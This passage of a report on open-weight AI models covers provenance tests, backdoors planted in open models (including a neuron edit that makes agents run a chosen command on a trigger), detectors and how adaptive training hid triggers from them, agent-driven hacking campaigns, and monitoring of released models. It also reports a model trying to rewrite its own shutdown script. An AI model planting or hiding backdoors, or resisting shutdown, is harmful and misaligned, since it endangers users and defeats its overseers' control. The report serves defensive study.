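This is useful because a model's description may be wrong. Help Net Security points out that a developer can claim in a model card to have trained a model from scratch after modifying someone else's. Some commercial products are also built on open models. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model partly on a Kimi model.

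In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models. It first compares their configuration files and, if those are inconclusive, extracts five signals from the weights. One signal is the geometric relationships between token embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token. These relationships are particular to a training run and survive fine-tuning. Another signal comes from the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning also changes little.

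The configuration stage saves a lot of work, but it can produce false matches. The kit classifies two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, although a developer can copy a specification without copying any weights. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered biology models separately from scratch with the same architecture. If Help Net Security's description of the kit is accurate, it would classify these models as related without checking their weights.

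A tester without access to a suspected copy's weights can compare its outputs with those of its possible parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives both models the same prompts and counts how often their outputs match. Because the outputs of unrelated models sometimes match too, the test also compares the suspected copy with a set of control models. It reports a connection only if the suspected copy's outputs match the parent's significantly more often than they match those of the closest-matching control.

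Suppose the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the best control on 400. Random variation in the difference would be around 22 prompts, so a gap of 200 is very strong evidence. If heavy fine-tuning had reduced the agreement to 430, the gap of 30 could easily be chance. Testing more prompts could help, but not if the suspect has changed so much that it looks like any other model.

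A student model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate another model's outputs, may match them often enough to show a connection in an output test but not in a weight comparison. Both results can be correct. A court deciding whether a company copied a file would care about the weights, while a developer who suspects someone of training on its model's answers would care about the outputs. Merged models are hard to trace with either method because they have several parents, and each parent's share of the similarity may be too small to detect.

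### A hub with a million models

Suppose a hub holds one million models, and 5,000 of them descend from a given parent. A test that finds 95% of the descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models would find 4,750 descendants, miss 250, and wrongly flag about 995 of the 995,000 unrelated models. About 17% of the flagged models would therefore be false matches, despite the test's 0.1% false-positive rate.

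For a less popular parent with 50 descendants, the same test would find 47 or 48 of them and still wrongly flag about 1,000 models, so more than 95% of its matches would be false. That might be fine for a researcher who can check each match by hand, but a hub shouldn't remove models on this evidence alone.

The hub in this example is checking models against one known parent. To build a complete family tree, it would have to compare every pair of models, and a million models make about 500 billion pairs. At one second per comparison, one machine can check all the models against one parent in under 12 days. Checking every pair would take it nearly 16,000 years, or 16 years with a thousand machines. With the same 0.1% error rate, checking every pair would also produce about 500 million false matches. Hugging Face has more than two million models, so it has about four times as many pairs.

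A hub could cut the work by calculating a short fingerprint for each model once and comparing only models with similar fingerprints. It would still have to determine which model was derived from which, because either of two similar models could be derived from the other, or both from a third model that isn't on the hub.

### Backdoors in recent open models

Knowing which model a copy came from doesn't reveal what somebody has since added to it. In 2026 several teams planted backdoors in open models to show what an attacker could do. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to put one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool and its trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another, called BadEngram, in the built-in memory that some newer models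 use to recall facts. Help Net Security reports that in one experiment they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) made even fewer changes, altering fewer than ten neurons in models built to act as agents. The altered models issued a chosen command when the input contained a trigger. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and never appeared in the harmless ones. The paper calls Qwen3.6-27B "equally vulnerable", but the highest success rate it lists for that model is 83.7%. The altered Qwen model did about as well as the original on mathematics and command-line tests, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor to the insurer.

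A single command can do serious damage if the agent has access to files, passwords and the network. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

Searching for suspicious words would miss some triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was fine-tuning the model, or a set of short strings scattered through a conversation.

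### How detectors look for them

Earlier in 2026, another Microsoft team had published a scanner for backdoors that an attacker trains into a model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that such models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included. The scanner makes use of this in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
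2. It looks for strings that recur in this text, since the trigger may be among them.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from normal. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows up in its attention (the calculation that determines how much each token draws on the others).

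The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Other detectors examine the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build one to detect their own kind of edit. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a statistic that ranks every vocabulary token by how likely it is to be part of a trigger, without running the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and compared ways of recovering their triggers. The scanner's results in the table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

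| Detector | Models tested | Found | False alarms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output | 0 of 13 clean models | The model has memorised a fixed trigger |
| Zeng and colleagues | Copies with their own kind of edit | 91.4% | 9.7% | The edit leaves unusual neurons |
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | A trigger token in 14 of 14 backdoors | – | The attacker hasn't adapted to the test |
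| Hughes and colleagues, best method | 1 to 70 billion parameters | The trigger in 42% of cases | – | The defender knows the attacker's aim |

The rates aren't comparable, because noticing that a model has a backdoor is easier than finding its trigger. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that something was odd about their models, but two other methods they tried recovered none of the triggers. Those methods failed because they kept finding ordinary jailbreaks with the same effect as the triggers.

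Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The scanner was less reliable when the backdoor's output varied. On six models trained to write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

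### Can a detector work without knowing the attacker's aim?

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for defenders who know neither the trigger nor its effect. Hughes and colleagues, however, argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. They point out that a model switches to Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and that this behavior is internally much like a backdoor. A detector that looked for every such behavior would raise constant false alarms. A well-made backdoor would also leave no trace until its trigger appeared.

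Bullwinkel and colleagues' results show that this objection is overstated for today's backdoors, since many leave traces. But it becomes stronger as attackers learn what detectors look for. Khilar tested this by training eight models with a penalty designed to hide the trigger from the statistic. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but the overall rule no longer picked it out.

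*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that partly gets around the problem by looking for a trigger's general subject. On a Llama-2-7B model whose trigger contained the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so an auditor who only tried them would see nothing wrong, but their subject might be a useful lead.

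### False alarms and original copies

Zeng and colleagues' detector would be hard to use to scan a whole model hub. If 100 of a million models contained their kind of backdoor, it would catch about 91 and wrongly flag about 97,000 clean ones, so only roughly one flagged model in 1,060 would have the backdoor. An insurer checking just the model it plans to use could accept a 10% chance of an unnecessary second check.

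Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam made a related criticism of Microsoft's post about this work, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). He told ITPro, in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, that the post gave no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The research paper does give rates from a controlled test. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show a scanner can catch an attacker who designs around it, and that objection still stands.

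Comparing the copy with its original is a more reliable check, and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Zeng's co-authors, says that reliable detection requires it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas their backdoor changes a few by a lot, so it stands out when the two files are compared. The insurer therefore has to know the true parent and have a trustworthy copy of it, and signatures and ancestry tests can help with both. The comparison probably works less well for a backdoor that an attacker added through ordinary fine-tuning, because the harmful changes could be as spread out as the harmless ones. It also won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

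A company could also retrain the model to try to remove any backdoor. Harvey reports that further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in Anthropic's study. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one kind of training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes more specialised training that did better without knowing the trigger. It also cites probes that detected when a model was about to misbehave, scoring over 99% on a measure of how well they distinguished those moments from others. The operator would have to run such a probe constantly, and the tests used models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

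### Proof of training

All these methods try to work out a model's history from the finished weights. With a proof of training, the developer would instead provide cryptographic evidence of that history. It would first publish hashes of its starting weights, training data and code, which would commit it to these inputs without revealing them. It would then prove, for each training update, that the new weights followed from the old ones and the next batch of data, and combine these proofs into one short proof that anyone could check.

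Such a proof would settle a model's ancestry, because it would show which weights the training started from. It could also support claims that outsiders can't check today. For example, Moonshot could prove, without publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, that it had run a particular filter on that data.

The obstacle is cost, because proving a calculation cryptographically takes far more computing than doing it, and training a language model involves an enormous number of calculations. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the training, the $48,000 estimated earlier for training a *Deep Ignorance* model would become $48 million, and the leading open models are hundreds of times larger. Processors may also add up the rounded numbers used in training in different orders, which can change the result, so the developer would have to fix every such detail for the proof to work.

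To reduce the computation needed, the developer could save checkpoints and let an auditor repeat only some of the training segments between them. If 1% of the segments were false, an auditor who repeated 300 random ones would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if only one segment in 10,000 were false, the same audit would have a 97% chance of missing it. The auditor would need to see the training data and would have to allow for small differences in results between processors, which leaves some room for cheating.

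Even a complete proof would show only that the developer had trained the model as described. If the training data had contained 250 poisoned documents from the start, the proof would be valid and the model would still have the backdoor.

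## What can be monitored after release?

A company can check the model file it plans to run, but that won't show what other people are doing with their copies. Some of that use still leaves traces on model hubs, hosting companies' servers, and cyberattack victims' networks. In autumn 2026, security companies and the FBI used such traces to learn what hackers were doing with DeepSeek's open-weight models and roughly which of the models they used. It is much less clear where those models were running, which determines whether anyone could have cut the hackers off.

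### Where use leaves traces

| Place | What is visible | Who can act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | The hub | Everything after the download, and copies on other sites |
| Inference host | Accounts, payments, and prompts and answers if the host keeps them | The host | Private copies, and who is behind a stolen account |
| Company running its own copy | Its users' prompts and what the model does on its systems | The company | Anything it chose not to log |
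| Internet-facing server | The program that is running, and sometimes the model's name | The server's owner or its hosting company | Servers behind a firewall |
| Fine-tuning service | The training examples and the finished model | The service | Fine-tuning on private or rented machines |
| Victim of misuse | The damage, and traces of the attacker's tools | The victim, security companies and police | Attacks that nobody notices, and often the model's identity |

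Only the first row of the table covers someone who downloads a model, runs it at home and keeps everything they make with it private.

A fine-tuning service can read a customer's examples before training on them. It also needs to test the finished model before handing it over, because even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. A customer the service turns away can still download the weights and do the same training elsewhere.

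A company that runs its own copy of a model can see the most about how people use the model, if it keeps logs. But it may have trouble telling its own AI traffic from someone else's. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes malware that disguised messages to its operator as requests to a language model. A company could have noticed the disguise by inspecting the messages, because they lacked the access key, model name and conversation that a real request contains. If it checked only the web address, it might well have mistaken them for ordinary chatbot use.

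### Downloads and derivatives

A hub's download count is the most accessible measure of how widely people use an open model, but it is a poor one. A small software team whose testing system fetches a new copy 40 times a day would add about 1,200 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads the same model once and serves it to 5,000 employees would add one. The count also includes people who never run the model and misses those who get it from a colleague. Compressed versions on other accounts have their own counts, which someone has to find and add up.

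Download counts are more useful for following trends, provided that people's habits don't change much. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper shows research in which adoption of open models on Hugging Face grew exponentially. That is good evidence of rapid growth, but it doesn't show how many people use the models or what they do with them.

Derivative models that have lost their safeguards are also hard to count. Casper found about 7,000 on Hugging Face by searching for two labels that uploaders commonly use. In 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 by searching for only one of those labels. Because the narrower search found more models, the number has probably grown, though uploaders may also have changed which labels they prefer.

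Both figures come from searching model names, so they miss models whose uploaders called them something else, count a model several times if people uploaded it in several sizes, and include failed attempts that still refuse. Testing a random sample would give a better estimate. Suppose a popular model has 20,000 derivatives, and researchers run refusal tests on 500 of them and find that 25, or 5%, answer nearly everything. That suggests about 1,000 such models in all, with a margin of error of roughly 400 either way. Repeating the test each quarter would show how fast the number was growing.

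Even an accurate count of model copies with their refusals removed might be a poor measure of the danger. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. If he is right, the hundredth such copy of a model adds little danger beyond the first. It would be more useful to know how soon after a release the first working copy appears and how many people download the most popular ones.

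### When a hub removes a file

A hub can delete a model, close the uploader's account or make the page harder to find. None of this affects copies that people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name. The hub can block exact copies by their hashes, but to recognise an altered copy it would need a watermark or an ancestry test, and both produce some false matches.

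ARTEX, the program behind many of the autumn's attacks, shows how little withdrawing a program may achieve. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as an open-source penetration testing tool that directs a team of AI agents. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) recounts that he made the code unavailable on October 8 after reports of abuse. Copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. A hacking group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days after the withdrawal.

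ARTEX is ordinary code and much smaller than a large model's weights. Fewer people will keep a copy of a file over a terabyte, so quick removal might do more to limit the spread of a very large model. Small models are much easier to keep and share, so removing one mainly affects people who would have found it through the hub and don't know where else to look.

Nvidia signed an agreement on September 2, 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the largest hub, and confirmed it publicly the next day. International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* gives the price as about $11.9 billion, plus up to $1 billion to retain employees. As of December 4, the sale still needed approval from regulators, and the companies were aiming to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging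 Face Deal* (2026).

Nvidia has committed to letting people keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, in line with Hugging Face's existing practices. That should reassure users who feared Nvidia would favour its own products, but it is also a reason not to expect much stricter moderation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that Nvidia has said its resources could improve safety and model evaluation on the site. Hugging Face hosts over 3 million models, so it can't test them all thoroughly. It could start with the most downloaded derivatives of the most capable models, since testing those relatively few models would cover a large share of downloads.

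### What a host can see

Apart from the developer of a closed model, an inference host is best placed to see misuse, because every request passes through its servers. LameHug, for example, is malware that sent requests to a model on Hugging Face and ran the commands it got back on the victim's computer. The model's host could in principle have seen the requests and closed the attackers' account, cutting off every infected machine at once. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, someone would have had to find that server and shut it down.

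However, a host may not know who its customer is. On November 13, Amazon reported on ARTEX activity that its decoy systems had recorded over about a month. In the most prominent campaign, attackers stole customers' keys for accessing AI models, then used them to pay for the computing needed to steal more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the campaign as self-sustaining. In such a case, an identity check leads the host to the owner of the stolen key. The owner may notice the bill, though, and the host can look for accounts whose behavior suddenly changes sharply.

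A host also needs to watch its own models. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder replaced the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model that Prime Intellect was serving to customers. The replacement, a publicly available copy that someone had modified to refuse almost nothing, stayed in place from November 8 to 10. Prime Intellect disclosed the swap on November 19. When it tested the modified weights on two benchmarks of general ability, they scored the same as the original weights.

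Customers who checked only whether the model still did its job well would have missed the swap, but a few refusal tests would have caught it. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of the prompts in a test set, and the host sends ten of them every hour. The original would answer all ten only about once in ten billion tries, so ten answers would almost certainly mean something was wrong, and the host would have learned of the swap within about an hour. The host could also compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash of the file it meant to serve, which would catch changes that don't affect refusals.

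The swap also makes a model's name in a log less reliable. During those 53 hours, an investigator who found "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" in a Prime Intellect customer's records would have blamed the wrong version.

### Scanning for servers

Researchers can look for servers that their owners have left open to the internet. A scanner contacts a very large number of addresses and recognises a program by how it responds. Many programs for running models also list the models they have loaded, so a scan can sometimes record which models people are using.

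In November 2026 the security company Check Point did this for ARTEX, looking for the dashboards through which operators direct the agents rather than for models. Shivam reports that Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted a dashboard, of which 1,608 were publicly reachable at the time. Ten were so badly configured that the researchers could get into their databases.

A scan like this shows that a tool has spread more reliably than it counts attackers. Some of the dashboards may belong to companies testing their own networks, which the developer says is ARTEX's purpose. One group may run several dashboards, and a server that changes its address can be counted twice. The scan also misses dashboards that careful operators hide behind a firewall, so the 1,608 it found probably overrepresent careless operators and beginners.

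Scans of model servers also give a skewed picture of who is using a model. They would find a hobbyist's server that was left without a password, but miss those of hospitals and intelligence agencies, which have reason to keep their servers private. A scan may show a model's name, but the owner can give a file any name. Scans also don't usually show what people ask the model, and researchers who access a server without permission to find out may be breaking the law.

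The ten databases were therefore more informative than the other 1,598 dashboards, though they are a small, non-random sample. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the FBI also examined ARTEX systems under attackers' control and concluded that Chinese models were the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' abilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when the operator described the work as penetration testing.

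### The Vapor Panda attacks

The October 29 report by the security company CrowdStrike is the fullest test so far of whether outsiders can trace misuse of an open model. CrowdStrike linked an ARTEX control server to Vapor Panda, a group it associates with China. Over 11 days, the group used that server against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms, in at least 14 countries.

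A CrowdStrike executive said that ARTEX could exceed 1,500 commands an hour, while a human hacker typically enters up to 40. But a person was still in charge. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points, and the agents tried another approach when one failed.

The number of successful attacks is less certain. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the group compromised about 140 targets, some counted with only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine targets. In one case the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines that weren't running CrowdStrike's detection software. A company that learns about attacks mainly through its software tends to miss attacks on machines without it, so even a careful count may be too low.

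Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. CrowdStrike may have recognised DeepSeek from the recovered transcripts, but the coverage of its report doesn't explain how. It also doesn't specify whether the group used DeepSeek's own service, rented access from another host or ran the weights itself.

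Ding and Anderson don't say that Vapor Panda ran a model locally, though they mention the attacks soon after noting that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them that way, which might suggest it did. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones. It appears to work with any service that uses the same programming interface as OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Programs for running a private copy of a model commonly offer that interface too, so the use of ARTEX doesn't show whether Vapor Panda ran its model locally.

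The amount of text involved also doesn't show what kind of computer ran the model. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens. Spread over all 11 days, that is nearly 1,500 tokens per second, and more if the intrusion was shorter. That rate suggests a server rather than a home computer. But agents resend much of the same text at every step, and software can reuse its earlier work on that text, so the real load may have been far smaller.

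The answer determines who could have intervened. If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and closed the account, as with a closed model. If the group used another host, that host could have done the same. If it ran its own copy, no AI company could have done anything by then. Incident reports would be much more useful if they routinely gave the model's exact version, the evidence for identifying it and the address the attackers sent their requests to. The operator chooses the model in ARTEX's settings, so investigators who obtain a control server may be able to recover all of this.

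Investigators often can't tell which AI model was used in an attack. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had used DeepSeek at several stages of their attacks. But the firm said it couldn't always identify the model, and in one attack on a Taiwanese company's email it could say only that the hackers had likely used DeepSeek. A table of incidents by model would therefore leave out many incidents or include guesses.

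Closed models aren't always monitored better in practice. The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks* also describes an attack on a Western think tank in which a seller of hacking tools got help from ChatGPT. Researchers found out because somebody had left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. OpenAI didn't answer questions about it, so it isn't clear whether its own monitoring had detected the activity. But OpenAI at least had the requests on its servers and could search them afterwards.

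### Misuse that happens offline

In the Vapor Panda attacks, the victims' networks held evidence even if the model ran in private. Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery can leave much less evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed, has reported that offenders prefer open models. According to Casper's account of its findings, offenders prefer them because they can generate images offline on their own devices, where there is little opportunity to moderate or detect the content.

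An offender can download an image model once and then run it offline, where no hosting company sees the prompts and investigators have no hacked network to examine. Other people can discover the images only if the offender shares them or police seize the device. A charity that searches the internet therefore counts only the images that offenders share, and the number they make could be far higher.

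Monitoring can help mainly before and after the images are made. Hubs can remove models fine-tuned to make them, and the small add-on files that do the same job. Websites and messaging services can detect images that someone tries to spread, though new images are harder to catch than known ones because there is no earlier copy to compare them with. Neither step helps much against someone who already has the model and shares nothing.

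### What the developer can still do

A developer that has published its model's weights can't patch the copies others have downloaded, but it can still collect information, influence the companies that serve the model, and help the people attackers are likely to target. Casper and colleagues list several such measures, including incident reporting systems and withdrawing models that prove hazardous.

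The cheapest way for a developer to monitor a released model is to provide an address for reports and have someone answer them. Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to give instructions for serious crimes, then reported the method to Moonshot. Mindgard told CBS News that it had received no reply. Replying would not have changed the copies already on people's machines, but it might have let Moonshot warn hosts, who can add a filter the same day, and test its next model for the same weakness.

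The developer can also track its model's derivatives. It could look for new ones each week, run a short set of refusal and ability tests on the most popular, and ask the hub to take down any built for crime. The tests would give it early warning of what people have added to the model, for instance if a derivative had become much better at hacking than the original. A takedown would make a derivative harder to find, so fewer new people would use it, but it would not remove copies already downloaded.

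Agreements with hosts can do more, because one host can change what thousands of customers use. The developer could ask hosts to run a guard model, report serious misuse, check that they are serving the right weights and switch to a corrected version within a set time. It might also require them to give notice sooner than the nine days that passed between the end of the Prime Intellect swap and its disclosure. A developer has the most bargaining power before release, when hosts want early access. Once it has published the weights under a permissive licence, a host can refuse new conditions and keep serving the old version.

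The developer also needs to repeat its own tests. A developer that finished its hacking tests in June 2026 would not have tried its model with ARTEX, which appeared in July. Testing again every few months, and whenever an important new tool appears, would show whether the original judgement still holds. If it doesn't, the developer can tell hosts and defenders what has changed and hold back its next model.

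Security notices may be the most useful measure once old copies are in circulation, because an organisation that is warned of a flaw and fixes it is protected from anyone who would have exploited it, whichever model or copy they run. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August.

Some of the fixes are simple. Vapor Panda's operator targeted a Greek government body by giving the agents a 2022 export from the mail server, which contained authentication keys that had probably never been replaced. The agents used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. Replacing the keys would have blocked this method. CrowdStrike's first recommendation after the attacks was to replace keys and passwords after any suspected leak, including those in old backups, according to National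 Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026). CrowdStrike also lists traces that ARTEX leaves in commands and account names, which will help for a while, although anyone with the code can change them.

Businesses that aren't looking for a fix will often still move to a replacement version if it is cheaper or better at their work, and they get its safeguards too. Attackers may also care about cost. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which is more powerful than the DeepSeek models hackers were using but which TeamT5 believed was too expensive for them to run. If a safer model were much cheaper, some attackers might switch to it, unless they needed an ability it lacked.

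A developer that wants to monitor use more closely has to withhold part of the model. Casper describes split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the others on its own servers. Every use then passes through the developer, which can refuse a request or turn the model off. Users can no longer work offline or keep their data private, and researchers still have to make such systems secure and efficient. Split deployment is probably better understood as a step towards release than as a way to monitor a fully open model.

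### Privacy

Strict monitoring by hosts would expose the patient information of a small clinic that rents access to a model because it can't afford the hardware. It wouldn't affect the privacy of a hospital that runs its own copy.

The host can have software check each message, keep only the ones it flags and delete the rest, so people don't need to read everything. But serious misuse is so rare that most flags will be wrong. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are part of an attack. Software that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Reading them all would be expensive, and nearly everyone whose messages the staff read would have done nothing wrong.

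Looking at accounts instead of single messages would help a host find attackers. A customer who sends 100 harmless requests a day would get about one false flag. An attacking agent might send thousands of requests and have half of them flagged, so it would stand out even if the host kept only daily totals. Staff could then read messages from the few accounts with unusually high totals. A company that tests the security of its clients' networks would stand out too, and the host would have to ask for proof that the clients had agreed. Attackers could respond by spreading their requests over many stolen accounts, which would make each account look more ordinary.

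### Would monitoring drive attackers to private machines?

People who object to monitoring hosts argue that it will catch careless users and push determined ones to run their own copies, where nobody can see them. Users can clearly do this with open weights, and if they did, investigators would have less information than they have now.

Attackers' current behaviour suggests that many would rather use hosted models than run their own. The attackers Amazon observed stole keys for hosted models, although they could have downloaded capable weights for free. Running a large model privately takes expensive hardware and some skill, and the FBI has warned that ARTEX appeals partly to people with little expertise. If hosts made misuse harder, some of these people would give up or settle for a weaker model that fits on their own computer. Others would look for a host that doesn't check for misuse,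 so the benefit depends on how many hosts take part.

The objection is strongest for models that run on cheap hardware. Someone who makes abuse images at home doesn't need a host, so monitoring hosts more closely would hardly affect them. The objection is also strong for well-funded groups. A government's hackers can buy or rent all the processors they need, so losing access to hosts would probably delay them by a few weeks and cost them some money.

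## Who decides whether weights may be released, and by what rules?

In Europe, the United States and China, the developer usually decides whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them ends most of the developer's control over the model, so this decision matters more than anything the developer can do afterwards. In December 2026, DeepSeek set out rules for making this decision, and other companies have proposed releasing models in stages. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, but neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get a regulator's approval before publishing weights.

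### DeepSeek's policy

On December 3, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of how it will manage severe risks from its models (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The company still favours open weights and mostly publishes them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. But it will now decide whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model through its own website and API, so it could offer a model without publishing the weights. DeepSeek hasn't announced that any particular model will be closed-weight (Exame, 2026).

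DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological hazards
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction

In each area, the company compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. The comparison determines the new model's level for that area.

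| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, steps to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
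| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after the company applies its protections.

DeepSeek will run tests without its server filters on every model it might publish, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports.

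TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a requirement to test the model without service-level safeguards such as filters. This leaves the model's own refusals in place, which can hide its knowledge, as they did in OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss. To estimate the worst case, DeepSeek would also have to remove the refusals and train the model further on the dangerous subject.

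DeepSeek also plans to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It reasons that a model able to deceive people is less worrying if it has no inclination to. That is fair for a model on DeepSeek's own servers, but a harmless tendency should count for much less when the weights are open, because a little fine-tuning can change it.

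### Weak in biology, strong in hacking

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that gets these scores out of 100 on tests of the four areas. (The numbers are invented, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.)

| Area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 55 | 70 | 48 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 77 | L3 |
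| Manipulation | 50 | 65 | 52 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 35 | L1 |

Rating each area separately shows that the new model is better at hacking than any available model, open or closed. DeepSeek would miss this if it looked only at average scores. The new model averages 53, a modest improvement on the 51 of the open model people can already download, and far below the closed model's 66.

The model's low biology score isn't enough to allow release, because anyone who downloads the weights also gets its hacking ability. An L3 rating in a single area therefore puts the whole model under the strictest rule, and DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show a safety margin for cyberattacks. It could still offer API access if the model passed the separate assessment for that.

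If DeepSeek can't show the margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. Suppose it retrains the model without hacking material and the cyber score drops from 77 to 70, which makes the model L2 in that area and removes the need for a documented margin. If someone could fine-tune the model back to 77 in an afternoon, the retraining would have lowered the rating much more than the risk. DeepSeek would have to try restoring the skill itself before relying on the lower score.

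The choice of test can also change the level, so a company that wanted to avoid the committee could pick the test that gives its model a lower level. If DeepSeek's rules applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's model with reduced hacking skills, it would be L2 on ExploitBench, where it scored 74.7, between GLM-5.3's 54.4 and Claude Opus 5.5's 91.0. It would be L1 on Moonshot's own test, where it scored 81.0, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 85.7.

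### Who checks the margin?

DeepSeek's new ethics committee must approve the release of any model rated L2 or L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says the committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security, legal and product, and may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate models to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. This should make it harder for someone with a launch deadline to influence the results, although both groups still work for the same company.

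DeepSeek keeps the evidence for the margin in internal records. It says each model card will confirm which risks the company evaluated and explain why it published the model, but it hasn't promised to publish the full analysis. Outsiders may learn that the committee found a margin but not how wide it was.

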